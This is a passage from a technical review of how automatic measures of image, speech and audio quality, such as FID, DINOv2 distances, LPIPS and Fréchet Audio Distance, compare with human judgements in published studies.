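where γ is the signal-to-noise ratio, Γ is its highest value, e_γ is the denoiser's error and E is an average over the noise. The method works because the best possible denoiser's error depends on only two things, the added noise and the slope of the log probability around the noisy image. Both images receive the same noise, so it cancels in step 4 and leaves the difference between the slopes.

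For a single normally distributed feature with variance v, two values that differ by Δ have errors that differ by Δ/(1 + γv). With no upper limit on γ, the integral is Δ²/v, so the distance is Δ/√v. Suppose overall brightness has a variance of 100 and speckle has a variance of 1. A change of 5 units then gives a distance of 0.5 for brightness but 5 for speckle, because natural images vary much less in speckle. Stopping the integral at Γ = 1/4 lowers the speckle distance to 2.2 and hardly changes the brightness distance. Real images do not follow a normal distribution, so the sensitivities vary from picture to picture.

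With Γ = 1/4, IEM was competitive with measures trained on human ratings, including LPIPS, DISTS and PieAPP, on three collections of distorted photographs (TID2013, LIVE and CSIQ). It performed poorly on textures, which DISTS was designed to handle.

A second version did much better on textures, where only DISTS beat it. It weights each difference in errors by the log ratio of the two images' probabilities. Two samples of the same texture are probably about equally likely, which would keep their distance small. But this version, with a Γ of one million, did poorly on the three collections of distorted photographs. Ohayon and colleagues got good results on both kinds of test only by training the weighting, which had about three million parameters, on human ratings and texture samples.

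Defining a perceptual distance therefore requires choosing Γ and the weighting, in addition to knowing the distribution of natural images. The right choice depends on whether viewers will be comparing damage or texture. Ohayon and colleagues acknowledge that they have no principle for choosing either Γ or the weighting.

If IEM follows the distribution, unnatural pictures should rarely score well on it. To test this, Ohayon and colleagues started with very noisy copies of photographs and adjusted them to minimise various measures while keeping the total pixel error fixed. Minimising IEM gave natural-looking pictures that preserved the original's structure, while minimising LPIPS or DISTS left visible artefacts. The researchers judged the results by eye and did not run a viewing test. IEM is likely to be weaker at detecting changes that leave the picture natural, such as replacing one face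 with a similar one. The test collections contain distortions and textures, so they can't be used to measure how serious this weakness is.

### Prediction errors of image generators

If perception depends on the statistics of natural images, a generator that has learned those statistics should make larger prediction errors on pictures that look unnatural to people. Fukiage's October 2026 study tests this idea most directly. Fukiage measures prediction error by adding noise to a picture and averaging the generator's squared error over many noise levels. The results below are again for the increase in error from the original picture to the altered one.

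Turning the eyes and mouth upside down makes an upright face look grotesque, but people hardly notice the change when the whole face is upside down. The generators showed the same pattern. For viewers, the change reduced naturalness by 2.73 standard deviations in upright faces and 1.09 in inverted ones. Across the 25 generators, the median increase in error was 2.24 standard deviations for upright faces and 0.84 for inverted ones.

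Fukiage also compared the generators with encoders and standard quality measures. The table shows median correlations with viewers' ratings. For generators and encoders, it covers only the five best on each task, and Fukiage chose the best layer of each encoder after seeing the results.

| Score | Altered faces | Altered lighting |
|---|---|---|
| Increase in generator's prediction error | 0.82 | 0.60 |
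| Distance between encoder features | 0.66 | 0.49 |
| Measures that use the original, including LPIPS and DISTS | 0.10 | 0.25 |
| Measures that do not use the original | 0.09 | 0.01 |

The generators did best even though the choice of layer favoured the encoders. But much of the agreement on faces comes from the large difference between upright and inverted faces. After Fukiage removed the average effect of each condition, the median correlation across all 25 generators fell from 0.75 to 0.41 on faces and from 0.33 to 0.27 on lighting.

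A generator trained only on ImageNet reached 0.58 on faces, so the agreement does not require training on human preferences. But viewers strongly objected when a reflection was slightly the wrong colour, while the generators' errors rose only a little. Larger generators were more sensitive to altered reflections but agreed no better with viewers about them.

Prediction errors also failed to match human ratings of the distorted photographs in CSIQ, where IEM did well. Both methods rely on removing noise, but Fukiage's method compares the sizes of the errors, while IEM compares the errors pixel by pixel. If the errors on two pixels are 5 and 0 for one image and 0 and 5 for the other, the two images have the same overall error, but IEM measures a difference. Blur can even reduce the size of the error, because a smooth picture is easier to predict. The results support a link between perception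 and image statistics but do not justify using a generator's prediction error as a general quality score.

### What classifiers learn to ignore

These principles explain why networks trained on natural images might agree with people, but training them to classify can also make them disagree. A photograph of a cat has the same label whether it is clear or foggy, so training gives a classifier no reason to preserve the difference. If fog causes mistakes, training reduces its effect on the features. Because of this learned invariance, a quality measure based on these features can be expected to miss visible flaws that do not change the label.

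Bhardwaj and colleagues found a likely example. They added fog to ImageNet photographs, scored the result with each measure, and calculated how much random noise would give the same score. The equivalent amount of noise was lower for LPIPS than for PIM or MS-SSIM, although people can see even the lightest fog at a glance. Bhardwaj and colleagues suggest that LPIPS is less sensitive to fog because of its classifier, but they do not consider the experiment conclusive. The experiment measures fog relative to noise, so a measure that is unusually sensitive to noise would give the same result.

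Invariance could also explain why stronger classifiers sometimes make worse measures. Longer training should remove more irrelevant detail, and Kumar and colleagues got better agreement with viewers when they stopped training early. Giving the features new weights closed about half of the gap in agreement between their 6-layer and 200-layer networks. The remaining half might be due to lost information, but the half that closed cannot be, since new weights cannot restore what the features no longer contain.

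However, networks can lose detail without learning any labels. When Bhardwaj and colleagues trained the VGG16 network on video frames, its final outputs scored 57.3% on BAPPS. Adding features from its earlier layers raised the score to 67.5%. Depth may account for some of the decline that Kumar and colleagues found, but it cannot explain why the same 50-layer network got worse with more training. Invariance fits that result better. The case for invariance would be much stronger if the most accurate classifiers did worse mainly on changes that leave objects easy to recognise, such as fog, rather than on damage that makes them hard to classify.

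## Human judgements of whole image generators

FID and the other set distances give one score to a whole generator, so testing them requires one human score per generator. For generators that imitate a collection of photographs, viewers try to tell the generated pictures from real ones. For generators that work from a written description, viewers usually choose the better of two generated pictures.

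### The real-or-fake test

Zhou and colleagues wanted a test that would give the same result when repeated. They admitted only viewers who had correctly judged at least 65% of the real images and 65% of the generated ones in a trial round of 100, half of each kind. Viewers then earned two cents for each correct answer. A separate group of viewers judged each generator. Each group had 30 people because larger groups reduced the uncertainty in the error rate only slightly.

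Viewers mistook more real faces for generated ones when the generator was better. With the best face generator, they took 62.2% of the generated faces for real and 39.3% of the real faces for generated, for an overall error rate of 50.7%. With the worst generator, the two figures were 1.7% and 5.9%.

The table shows all six face generators. CelebA contains small portraits of celebrities, and FFHQ contains large, sharp portraits. Truncation restricts the generator's random inputs.

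| Generator | Human error rate | FID |
|---|---|---|
| StyleGAN, truncated (CelebA) | 50.7% | 131.7 |
| ProGAN (CelebA) | 40.3% | 2.5 |
| StyleGAN, truncated (FFHQ) | 27.6% | 13.8 |
| StyleGAN, not truncated (FFHQ) | 19.0% | 4.4 |
| BEGAN (CelebA) | 10.0% | 67.7 |
| WGAN-GP (CelebA) | 3.8% | 43.6 |

Zhou and colleagues calculated a rank correlation of −0.03 between the two columns, where −1 would be ideal, and concluded that FID does not correlate well with human judgement. But that result depends almost entirely on the first row. The correlation among the other five generators is −0.80. An FID of 131.7 is also surprisingly high for faces that viewers could not tell from photographs, since truncation raised FID only to 13.8 on FFHQ.

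For four generators trained on CIFAR-10, the paper reports a correlation of +0.60 between FID and the error rate, which would mean that FID ranked them largely backwards, but the scores in its table give −0.80. The figures for FID and another measure, precision, seem to have been swapped. The experiment established a good way of testing generators, but it is weak evidence against FID.

### Forty-one generators

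Stein and colleagues used the same design on a much larger scale. They studied 41 generators: 13 for CIFAR-10, 11 for ImageNet, 9 for FFHQ faces and 8 for LSUN-Bedroom, a collection of bedroom photographs. They excluded generators trained on any other images, so that differences in training data could not affect the comparison.

At least 25 people judged each generator, and 1,036 took part in all. Each participant did 40 practice trials, then judged 100 real and 100 generated images, drawn from pools of 2,000 each. Participants saw the correct answer after every response. Some researchers avoid such feedback because participants may learn during the test. Stein and colleagues gave it because they wanted people to judge as accurately as they could, and in preliminary experiments they found no significant difference in error rate between the first and second halves of the test.

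Most of the generators belong to two families. A generative adversarial network, or GAN, is trained to produce images that a second network classifies as real. A diffusion model starts from random noise and removes it step by step. Diffusion models had significantly higher human error rates than every other family on CIFAR-10, ImageNet and bedrooms. On faces they did about as well as GANs, but only one of the nine face generators was a diffusion model.

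The GAN often had the better FID score, most clearly among the bedroom generators. The distance in the last column uses DINOv2 instead of Inception-v3 but keeps the Fréchet formula. Lower is better for both distances, but their scales are not comparable.

| Bedroom generator | Family | Human error rate | FID | Fréchet distance with DINOv2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ADM | Diffusion | 38.7% | 2.20 | 60 |
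| iDDPM | Diffusion | 29.7% | 4.54 | 166 |
| DDPM | Diffusion | 26.7% | 5.18 | 230 |
| StyleGAN | GAN | 21.7% | 2.65 | 240 |
| Unleashing Transformers | Transformer | 20.9% | 3.58 | 440 |
| Consistency model | Consistency | 15.5% | 8.27 | 429 |
| Diffusion-Projected GAN | GAN | 14.8% | 1.79 | 548 |
| Projected GAN | GAN | 14.2% | 2.23 | 636 |

Diffusion-Projected GAN, which is a GAN and not a diffusion model, had the best FID of the eight, but viewers spotted its images as fake more easily than those of six others. The DINOv2 ranking matches the viewers' ranking except that two adjacent models are swapped. FID also disagreed with viewers on ImageNet. StyleGAN-XL and the diffusion model DiT-XL/2 had nearly equal FIDs of 2.91 and 2.80, but viewers misjudged 15.3% of the images in StyleGAN-XL's test and 28.6% in DiT-XL/2's.

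Small gaps in FID are also unreliable because the score depends on how researchers shrink the real photographs. For one face generator, FID was 4.30 with one standard filter and 5.30 with another. The FIDs of the best two face generators in the study differed by only 0.15.

### Why the encoder matters

Stein and colleagues compared nine encoders. To find which parts of a picture each encoder responds to, they added one image to a large set and traced its influence on the Fréchet distance back to regions of the image. With Inception-v3, the influential regions were mostly outside the face in portraits and covered a single object in bedrooms. This is consistent with the network's training on ImageNet, which has no category for human faces. With DINOv2, the influential regions covered the main objects and the layout of the whole picture.

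DINOv2, MAE (a network that learns to fill in hidden parts of pictures) and a large version of CLIP all matched viewers' judgements much better than Inception-v3 did. SwAV, another self-supervised model, did poorly, as did a small version of CLIP, so training without labels did not guarantee a good match. A newer classifier trained on far more categories than Inception-v3 still concentrated on single objects, as Inception-v3 did.

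The Fréchet distance, its version corrected for sample size, and the kernel distance used in KID ranked the generators almost identically when they used the same encoder. The choice of encoder therefore seems to have affected these rankings much more than the blind spots and biases of the Fréchet formula did. However, KID has blind spots too, so differences that both distances miss could still have affected the rankings.

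Stein and colleagues recommend DINOv2 partly because it did well on these 41 generators. The best of nine encoders on one set of generators will probably do somewhat worse on another, so the recommendation needs testing on generators that weren't used to make it.

### Variety, rarity and copying

FID also measures variety, which viewers cannot judge when they see one picture at a time, so its defenders can argue that this justifies some of the difference between FID scores and viewers' judgements.

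Two comparisons support this defence. When Zhou and colleagues truncated StyleGAN's random inputs on FFHQ, the human error rate rose from 19.0% to 27.6%, while FID worsened from 4.4 to 13.8. When Stein and colleagues strengthened the guidance of DiT-XL/2, the error rate rose from 28.6% to 33.0%, while FID worsened from 2.80 to 17.24. The individual images became more convincing, but images of the same category became more alike.

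To measure the loss of variety, Stein and colleagues used the Vendi score, which compares every image in a set with every other and converts the similarities into an effective number of different images. The score for 100 images ranges from 1, if they are all identical, to 100, if they have nothing in common. For 100 images of one ImageNet category, the average was 15.9 for real photographs, 14.2 for DiT-XL/2 and 5.6 for the version with strong guidance. The higher FID was therefore reasonable in this case.

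However, variety could explain the general preference for GANs only if the diffusion models were less varied than the GANs, and Stein and colleagues found no such pattern on ImageNet. GigaGAN, a GAN, was further from the variety of real photographs than most diffusion models, yet had a better FID than most of them. Stein and colleagues measured variety with DINOv2, the encoder they recommend, so this check is not fully independent of their conclusion.

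The bedroom results support the same conclusion. Recall is the share of real images whose features lie close to those of some generated image, so a generator that leaves out many kinds of bedroom should have low recall. With DINOv2 features, recall was 0.75 for the diffusion model ADM and 0.23 for Projected GAN. Stein and colleagues point out that recall also tends to rise with image quality, so it does not measure variety alone. Still, these values do not support the idea that ADM fooled people by generating only a narrow range of bedrooms.

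A second possible explanation is that people mistake unusual pictures for generated ones. A generator that covered rare cases would then do worse in the human test. Stein and colleagues checked this by correlating how often people called each real photograph fake with how isolated its features were from those of other photographs. With DINOv2 features, the correlation was 0.01 on ImageNet and −0.02 on faces. On bedrooms it was 0.10, but fell to 0.02 when they removed the 6% of real images that people most often called fake. Some of the removed images were in fact computer-made scenes that had got into the collection.

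With Inception features, the correlation on CIFAR-10 was 0.28. Stein and colleagues attribute this to low-quality pictures in the collection. They may well be right, but the evidence is less complete here, because the correlation was still 0.22 after the most suspicious 6% of pictures were likewise removed.

A generator could also fool viewers by reproducing its training photographs. Several CIFAR-10 generators did reproduce some training images. On the other three collections, the researchers found no conclusive evidence of exact copies, and close imitations made up less than 0.5% of DiT-XL/2's images. They did not design the search to detect a generator that combines pieces of several photographs.

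### How much a few generators can prove

In *Can We Use Saliency Maps for the Evaluation of Generative Image Models?*, Ristori, Bindini and colleagues (2026) correlated these human error rates with many automatic measures. The table gives Pearson's correlation for the Fréchet distance with three encoders. One of them, SimCLRv2, is a self-supervised model that learns to recognise altered copies of the same picture. Brackets show approximate 95% intervals, calculated for this report from the correlation and the number of generators.

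| Images | Generators | Inception-v3 (FID) | DINOv2 | SimCLRv2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 13 | −0.96 (−0.99 to −0.87) | −0.98 (−0.99 to −0.93) | −0.37 (−0.77 to 0.23) |
| ImageNet | 11 | +0.37 (−0.30 to 0.79) | −0.76 (−0.93 to −0.29) | +0.52 (−0.12 to 0.85) |
| Bedrooms | 8 | −0.15 (−0.77 to 0.62) | −0.93 (−0.99 to −0.65) | −0.54 (−0.90 to 0.27) |
| Faces | 9 | −0.61 (−0.91 to 0.09) | −0.50 (−0.87 to 0.25) | +0.19 (−0.54 to 0.76) |

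Smaller distances should go with higher error rates, so a good measure has a correlation near −1. The +0.37 for ImageNet means that generators with worse FIDs tended to fool more people.

The intervals come from a standard approximation that treats the generators as a random sample. It converts a correlation r into z = ½ ln((1 + r)/(1 − r)), whose standard error is about 1/√(n − 3) for n generators. For the DINOv2 result on faces, r is −0.50 and n is 9, so z is −0.55 and its standard error is 0.41. Subtracting and adding 1.96 standard errors gives −1.35 and 0.25, which convert back to correlations of −0.87 and 0.25. Nine generators are therefore too few to tell whether the measure is excellent or useless on faces, or whether DINOv2 is worse there than Inception-v3.

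A single unusual generator can also change the result. On ImageNet, FID's correlation of +0.37 comes mainly from DiT-XL/2 with strong guidance, which really did lose variety. Without that generator, the correlation in Stein and colleagues' published scores is −0.03. This weakens the claim that FID ranks ImageNet generators backwards, but a measure with a correlation near zero still doesn't help a developer.

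The apparent success of FID on faces depends on one very poor generator, with an FID of 34.9 and a human error rate of 8.8%. Without it, the correlation weakens to −0.24 with Inception-v3 and about −0.33 with DINOv2. Neither encoder is much help in predicting which of the better face generators people find more realistic.

FID's agreement with viewers is more robust on CIFAR-10, where the correlation is still −0.87 among the eight generators with the highest human error rates. The images are only 32 by 32 pixels, so they contain little of the fine detail and complex layout that might make viewers' judgements differ from scores based on Inception-v3.

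The case for DINOv2 is strongest on bedrooms and ImageNet, where the whole interval for its correlation lies below zero. The Fréchet and KID distances give similar results, but the choice of formula may matter more than this suggests. When Ristori and colleagues combined DINOv2 with the Gaussian kernel that CMMD uses, the correlation strengthened on faces, from −0.50 to −0.79, and weakened on ImageNet, from −0.76 to −0.46. With so few generators, either change could be due to chance.

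### A score from saliency maps

Ristori and colleagues propose a measure that does not need an encoder trained for another job. They train a new classifier for each generator and use both its accuracy and a saliency map, which shows how much each pixel contributed to the classifier's decision. Their saliency-accuracy score (SAS) takes five steps:

1. Train a small network to separate 45,000 real images from 45,000 images by the generator.
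2. Measure its accuracy, a, on a set of real and generated images.
3. For each image, calculate the size of every pixel's contribution and take the median over the pixels.
4. Average these medians over all the images and multiply by a constant, w, to get the saliency s.
5. Combine accuracy and saliency as SAS = a + a^α (1 − s), where α is another constant.

Lower scores should mean more realistic images. Accuracy alone is too coarse a measure, because a network can often separate the two sets almost perfectly when people cannot. Ristori and colleagues set α to 100, so saliency counts only when the classifier makes very few mistakes. With s at 0.5, an accuracy of 0.99 gives a score of 0.99 + 0.37 × 0.5 = 1.17. At an accuracy of 0.95, the second term is about 0.003 and the score is 0.953.

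Each classifier is specific to the generator it was trained on. Those for faces recognised 99.5% of images by that generator but only 0.03% of faces by the others. Among such specialised classifiers, saliency tended to be higher for generators that fooled more people, which is why a higher s lowers the score. This relation comes from the experiments, not from a theory of perception.

The correlations between SAS and the human error rate were −0.77 on CIFAR-10, −0.69 on ImageNet, −0.96 on bedrooms and −0.90 on faces. All four were statistically significant, which was not true of the Fréchet distance with either Inception-v3 or DINOv2. SAS did much better than DINOv2 on faces but worse on CIFAR-10 and slightly worse on ImageNet. The bedroom comparison may not cover the same generators, because Ristori and colleagues list only seven, leaving out the consistency model. However, their results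 for older measures match Stein and colleagues' scores for all eight.

Some of the choices in SAS's design affect how well it agrees with human judgements. The constant w is 10 for the network that classifies larger images and 0.1 for the one that classifies CIFAR-10 images, because their saliency values differ in size. Changing α made little difference. Replacing the median with the entropy of the saliency map weakened the correlation to −0.45 on ImageNet and −0.62 on faces. Three methods that produce coarser saliency maps did not work reliably, and SAS agreed less well with human judgements when it used a different type of classifier network.

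Ristori and colleagues compared these options on the same human error rates they used to report the final results. A fair test would fix every constant before applying the score to new generators. SAS is fast enough for comparing finished generators, at about 35 minutes per generator against 25 for the DINOv2 distance, but it is too slow for repeated checks during training.

### Two versions of one text-to-image generator

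Text-to-image generators make a picture from a written description, or prompt. Developers commonly test them on captions from COCO, a collection of everyday photographs, and calculate the FID between the generated pictures and the photographs.

Jayasumana and colleagues tested FID on Muse, a generator that improves each picture over a series of steps. They compared the full version with one that stopped after 20 of 24 steps in the main stage and 3 of 8 in the stage that adds fine detail. Both versions used the same random inputs, so each pair of pictures had the same content and differed mainly in quality. Three raters judged each pair, for 1,633 prompts ranging from animals to abstract art.

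| | Full version | Stopped early |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs in which most raters preferred it | 92.5% | 6.9% |
| FID (lower is better) | 21.40 | 18.42 |
| KID (lower is better) | 0.0105 | 0.0080 |
| CMMD (lower is better) | 0.721 | 0.951 |

FID and KID both gave the better score to the version that raters rejected, and correcting FID for sample size did not help. Missing variety probably does not explain the disagreement, because the shared random inputs gave the two versions the same content. However, the raters saw pictures made from a list of prompts, while the automatic scores were computed on pictures made from COCO captions. The test also covered only one generator and one pair of settings, so it shows that FID can be badly wrong but not how often this happens.

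Jayasumana and colleagues then damaged pictures directly. They used VQGAN, a network that stores a picture as a grid of codes and can rebuild it from them, and replaced some codes with random ones. When each code had a 20% chance of being replaced, the damage was easy to see, but FID improved from 21.40 to 18.02. CMMD correctly worsened, from 0.721 to 1.190.

FID also improved over the first few levels of damage when Jayasumana and colleagues applied the procedure to the COCO photographs themselves. This suggests that the improvement for Muse's pictures did not arise just because they were cleaner than COCO's photographs and damage made the two more alike. Jayasumana and colleagues did not collect ratings of the damaged pictures and relied on the loss of quality being obvious. FID's inventors had shown that ordinary blur and noise worsen the score, so the failure concerns particular kinds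 of damage.

Stable Diffusion showed a milder version of the problem. Over the last two of its 100 steps, the pictures were still improving and CMMD fell steadily, but FID rose.

### Preferences and everyday photographs

Similarity to COCO may also be the wrong goal. In *Pick-a-Pic*, Kirstain, Polyak and colleagues (2023) argue that people mostly use these generators for pictures no camera could take. A watercolour of a dragon, for example, should not look like a photograph. They collected choices from people who had written their own prompts, and recommend using such prompts instead of, or at least alongside, COCO captions. They also trained a network called PickScore on human preferences. On about 14,000 of these choices, it agreed with people better than the other automatic measures did.

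FID is hard to apply to images generated from user prompts because there are no real photographs to compare them with. *Human Preference Score* (2023) instead used the closest match to each of 10,000 prompts from a huge collection of web images. The researchers calculated FID separately for 10,000 generated images that users had chosen and 10,000 that users had passed over, and concluded that FID may not be reliable for judging preference. This result may be partly due to poor matches between the prompts and the web images.

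FID also ignores the prompt. Suppose a generator draws a perfect cat for every dog prompt and a perfect dog for every cat prompt. If the two prompts are equally common, the generated pictures as a set match the real ones, and FID is zero. *Evaluating Text-to-Image Synthesis with a Conditional Fréchet Distance* (Koo, Hernandez and colleagues, 2025) uses this example to introduce cFreD, which compares the real and generated distributions for each prompt and averages the distances.

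In a one-feature version of the example, dogs have the value 1 and cats −1. The real pictures and the generated pictures each have mean 0 and variance 1, so the ordinary Fréchet distance is 0. But for the dog prompt, the real picture has the value 1 and the generated one −1, so the squared distance is 4. The cat prompt also gives 4, so cFreD is 4. In practice there is usually only one real picture per prompt, which is too few to calculate a mean and covariance. Koo and colleagues therefore estimate how picture features vary with text features across all the prompts, assuming that picture and text features jointly follow a normal distribution.

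A comparison of measures on recent generators used pictures that nine systems made from 1,000 COCO captions. The human ratings came from an online arena where visitors see two pictures and vote for one. The table shows how often each measure ranked two generators in the same order as the voters did. ImageReward and HPSv2 are networks trained on human preferences.

| Measure | Pairs of generators in the right order |
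|---|---|
| CMMD | 30.6% |
| Fréchet distance with DINOv2 | 36.1% |
| FID | 41.7% |
| cFreD | 66.7% |
| ImageReward | 80.6% |
| HPSv2 | 80.6% |

The first three measures did worse than chance, since guessing would get half the pairs right. Stable Diffusion 2.1 had the best FID but came seventh in the human vote, while Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large Turbo had the worst FID and came second. Koo and colleagues report squared correlations, which don't show whether a correlation is positive or negative. The Pearson correlations between their scores and the human ratings are +0.29 for FID, +0.54 for the DINOv2 distance and −0.57 for cFreD.

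DINOv2 therefore lost its advantage in this test. Unlike in the earlier test, voters judged preference rather than realism, and they saw different pictures from the ones the measures scored. With nine generators, the 95% intervals for DINOv2 and cFreD both include zero. The result is too uncertain to show that generators with smaller DINOv2 distances make less popular pictures, but it gives no reason to trust that distance as a measure of preference.

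Koo and colleagues report much better results in two other tests. In one, which compared nine older generators and a set of real photographs, cFreD ordered 91.1% of the pairs correctly and FID 86.7%. But in both tests the reference for each prompt was the picture people had liked best, which was not always a real photograph. A generator that often won the vote had many of its own pictures in the reference set, which reduced its distance from that set. The scores therefore depended partly on the human judgements they were supposed to predict. Koo and colleagues also chose cFreD's encoders from 43 image models and 43 text models, and analysed how that choice affected the results of one of these tests.

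### One face generator during training

FID matched human judgement much better when only a face generator's training time varied. In *Beyond FID*, Nierula, Melnik and colleagues (2026) saved 24 versions of one GAN during training, with FIDs from 20.84 down to 4.68. Twenty people saw 30 faces from each version and 720 photographs, each for 350 milliseconds, and judged whether each was real.

On average, people judged more faces to be real as FID fell. In a statistical model that gave the photographs an FID of zero, each additional point of FID reduced the odds of a "real" answer by about 27%. Participants also rejected faces from high-FID versions faster, which suggests they were more confident in those judgements. They agreed only moderately on individual faces, and differed most on those from the best versions.

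Nierula and colleagues then looked at faces whose ratings did not fit the FID of their version. Badly drawn glasses and unnatural skin made some faces from good versions look fake, while well-drawn glasses made some faces from poorer versions look real. They call these cases blind spots of FID. But FID gives all 30 faces from one version the same score, so it could not have predicted differences among them even with a perfect encoder. To show that FID gives too little weight to bad glasses, a study would have to compare two sets of faces that differ only in the quality of the glasses and check whether FID changes as much as the human error rate does.

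## Listening tests of feature distances for speech

Speech researchers usually test a proxy measure against the mean opinion score (MOS), the average of listeners' ratings on a five-point scale usually labelled "bad", "poor", "fair", "good" and "excellent". A recording's MOS also depends on the other recordings in the test, the instructions and the year, so it is a less stable standard than it seems.

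### Why MOS changes from test to test

Cooper and Yamagishi (2023), in *Investigating Range-Equalizing Bias in Mean Opinion Score Ratings of Synthesized Speech*, took the 187 systems whose ratings the 2022 VoiceMOS challenge used and played recordings from the best 93, 46, 23 and 11 to new groups of listeners. In the original test, nobody had given a 1 to any recording from the top 11 systems, but listeners who heard only those 11 gave many 1s. One synthesiser's average rating fell by 1.28 points. Listeners tend to use the whole scale whatever they hear, which is known as range-equalising bias.

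The ranking also changed. The top 11 systems' new scores had a rank correlation of 0.83 with their original scores when listeners heard them among 93 systems, but 0.31 when listeners heard only those 11. The original test found two significant differences among the 55 pairs of these systems, while the test with only the 11 systems found 25. Much of the original order among the top systems was therefore probably noise, and a MOS predictor trained on those ratings learns that noise too.

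Published scores for the same system can also change over the years. Cooper and Yamagishi cite Tacotron 2, a speech synthesiser that scored 4.53 in 2018, 4.20 in a 2020 study and 3.01 in a 2022 study. The listeners, sentences and training data differed, so the bias may explain only part of the drop.

Ratings also depend on what listeners are told and what they are asked to rate. *Evaluation of AI-Based Text-to-Speech Generators* (Göring, Khalid and Neidhardt, 2026) describes earlier research in which modern voices all scored highly, but ratings tended to fall when listeners learned what the voice was for. In the paper's own test, 14 listeners rated ten generators, and Google Translate came second for audio quality but seventh for naturalness.

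A MOS of 4.2 in one paper and 4.0 in another therefore does not show which generator is better. For the same reason, a fair test of a proxy measure correlates it with the scores from a single listening test.

### Distances between two recordings

*A Differentiable Perceptual Audio Metric Learned from Just Noticeable Differences* (Manocha, Finkelstein and colleagues, 2020) introduced DPAM, an audio counterpart of LPIPS. Listeners heard two recordings of about 2.5 seconds, one with extra damage such as noise, echo or compression, and said whether the two were exactly the same. After each answer, the software adjusted the damage towards the level at which that listener would say "same" half the time. This produced about 55,000 judgements close to the smallest differences people can hear.

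The distance is

D(x, y) = Σ_l 1/(T_l C_l) · ‖ w_l ⊙ (F_l(x) − F_l(y)) ‖₁,

where F_l(x) stands for the features at layer l, T_l for the number of time slices, C_l for the number of channels and w_l for the learned channel weights. The bars with a subscript 1 add up absolute values. If a layer has one time slice and two channels, with values of 3 and 4 in one recording and 4 and 2 in the other, and the weights are 1 and 0.5, the distance is (1 + 1)/2 = 1.

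DPAM uses every layer of a 14-layer network trained from scratch on the judgements. The table shows rank correlations with MOS in three published listening tests, with signs set so that higher values mean better agreement. VGGish is a classifier trained on the soundtracks of YouTube videos, and OpenL3 is a self-supervised model trained to match sound with pictures. PESQ is an older formula for rating the quality of telephone speech.

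| Distance | Inserted words | Generated speech | Restored high frequencies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared difference between spectrograms | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.00 |
| PESQ | 0.43 | 0.49 | 0.21 |
| VGGish features | 0.10 | −0.41 | 0.51 |
| OpenL3 features | 0.27 | 0.12 | 0.53 |
| DPAM's network, trained only to classify sounds | 0.60 | 0.37 | 0.00 |
| The same, with learned weights | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.48 |
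| DPAM | 0.71 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| CDPAM | 0.73 | 0.68 | 0.65 |

For images, LPIPS's agreement with viewers came mostly from the features of an ordinary classifier. For speech, the features of sound classifiers did well on one test and badly on another, and training the whole network on human judgements helped much more. The three tests cover only six, five and three algorithms, so small differences between rows mean little.

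DPAM did poorly when the damage was obvious. Its correlation was 0.10 on a collection of noisy speech processed by older noise-removal programs, where PESQ reached 0.68. Its successor, CDPAM (Manocha, Jin and colleagues, 2021), scored 0.71. CDPAM's encoder first learns to produce separate features for content and sound quality. This stage uses recordings that share either their words or their damage, and no listener judgements. The distance uses only the sound-quality features. Training then continues on the judgements used to train DPAM and about 30,000 new ones, in which listeners chose the recording closer to a reference. Before training on any judgements, the encoder scored 0.34, 0.58 and 0.60 on the three tests in the table.

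Self-supervised speech models can also provide a distance without any ratings. Ogg, Bishop and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Supervised Speech Quality Assessment (S3QA)*, put a clean recording and a damaged copy through WavLM-Large, average its last layer over time for each, and take 1 minus the cosine of the angle between the two averages. On rated speech from the NISQA collection, which includes simulated telephone damage, this distance had a rank correlation of −0.72 with MOS, weaker than PESQ's 0.90.

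Both measures need the clean original, so Ogg and colleagues trained another network, S3QA, to estimate the WavLM distance from the damaged recording alone. Its estimates had a correlation of only −0.49 with MOS. Their correlation with the actual WavLM distances was 0.74 on this collection, compared with 0.88 on the team's own test recordings, so errors in the estimates probably account for some of the weaker correlation with MOS.

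Averaging over time also discards much of the information about when each sound occurs. SpeechBERTScore instead compares each slice of the generated speech with the most similar slice of the reference, then averages these similarities. Two readings of a sentence at different speeds can therefore still match.

### Fréchet distances depend on the encoder

The Fréchet DeepSpeech Distance and the Fréchet Audio Distance both apply FID's formula to sound. The first uses 1,600 features from the speech recogniser Deep Speech 2, averaged over each clip. The second originally used 128 features from VGGish. Kilgour, Zuluaga and colleagues (2018) introduced it in *Fréchet Audio Distance* to evaluate programs that clean up music. They found that it had a correlation of 0.52 with human judgements of artificially distorted sound, compared with 0.39 for a standard measure based on the waveform.

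VGGish did much worse on generated sound effects. *Correlation of Fréchet Audio Distance With Human Perception of Environmental Audio* (Tailleur, Lee and colleagues, 2024) used 91 people's ratings of dog barks, footsteps, rain and four other kinds of sound made by nine generators. The rank correlation between the distance and the ratings was below 0.1 with VGGish. It was above 0.5 for both sound quality and fit to the category with the best PANNs network, a classifier trained on sounds that people had labelled. VGGish learned from labels for whole videos, which may not describe the soundtrack. Reducing every encoder to 128 features lowered the correlations by only about 0.01, so the number of features does not explain the difference.

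The choice of layer within a model matters too. In *Adapting Frechet Audio Distance for Generative Music Evaluation*, Gui, Gamper and colleagues (2023) asked ten people to rate 300 music excerpts and calculated a separate distance for each excerpt. Distances based on CLAP, a model trained to match sounds with descriptions, agreed best with the ratings, while those based on VGGish agreed poorly. In a related test on written descriptions of music, the fourth layer of the music model MERT predicted quality better than any other MERT layer. In the listening test, that layer predicted musical quality better than recording quality.

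Gui and colleagues also found that the collection of real music used for comparison affects the scores. With VGGish and the usual collection, four of the five excerpts with the worst scores were bagpipe music. *A Tutorial on Generative Models for Music Audio* (2026) warns that Fréchet Audio Distances from different papers are not comparable, because they depend on the encoder and the collection used for comparison.

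*An Empirical Analysis of Task-Induced Encoder Bias in Fréchet Audio Distance* (Jeong, 2026) tests how each encoder responds to different kinds of damage, using 2,620 speech recordings and 2,000 environmental sounds altered in known ways. With Whisper, a speech recogniser, the distance hardly changed when Jeong added noise or echo, but it changed more than with any other encoder when Jeong reversed the sound or shuffled pieces of it. This makes sense because a recogniser should produce the same transcript with or without noise, but the order of sounds determines the words. Distances based on Deep Speech 2 may also be insensitive to noise and echo. VGGish reacted too strongly to harmless changes. Raising the pitch by one semitone moved its score nine times as far as Whisper's, on a scale adjusted for each encoder's range. Jeong did not run a listening test, so the experiment doesn't show which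 encoder agrees best with people.

### TTSDS

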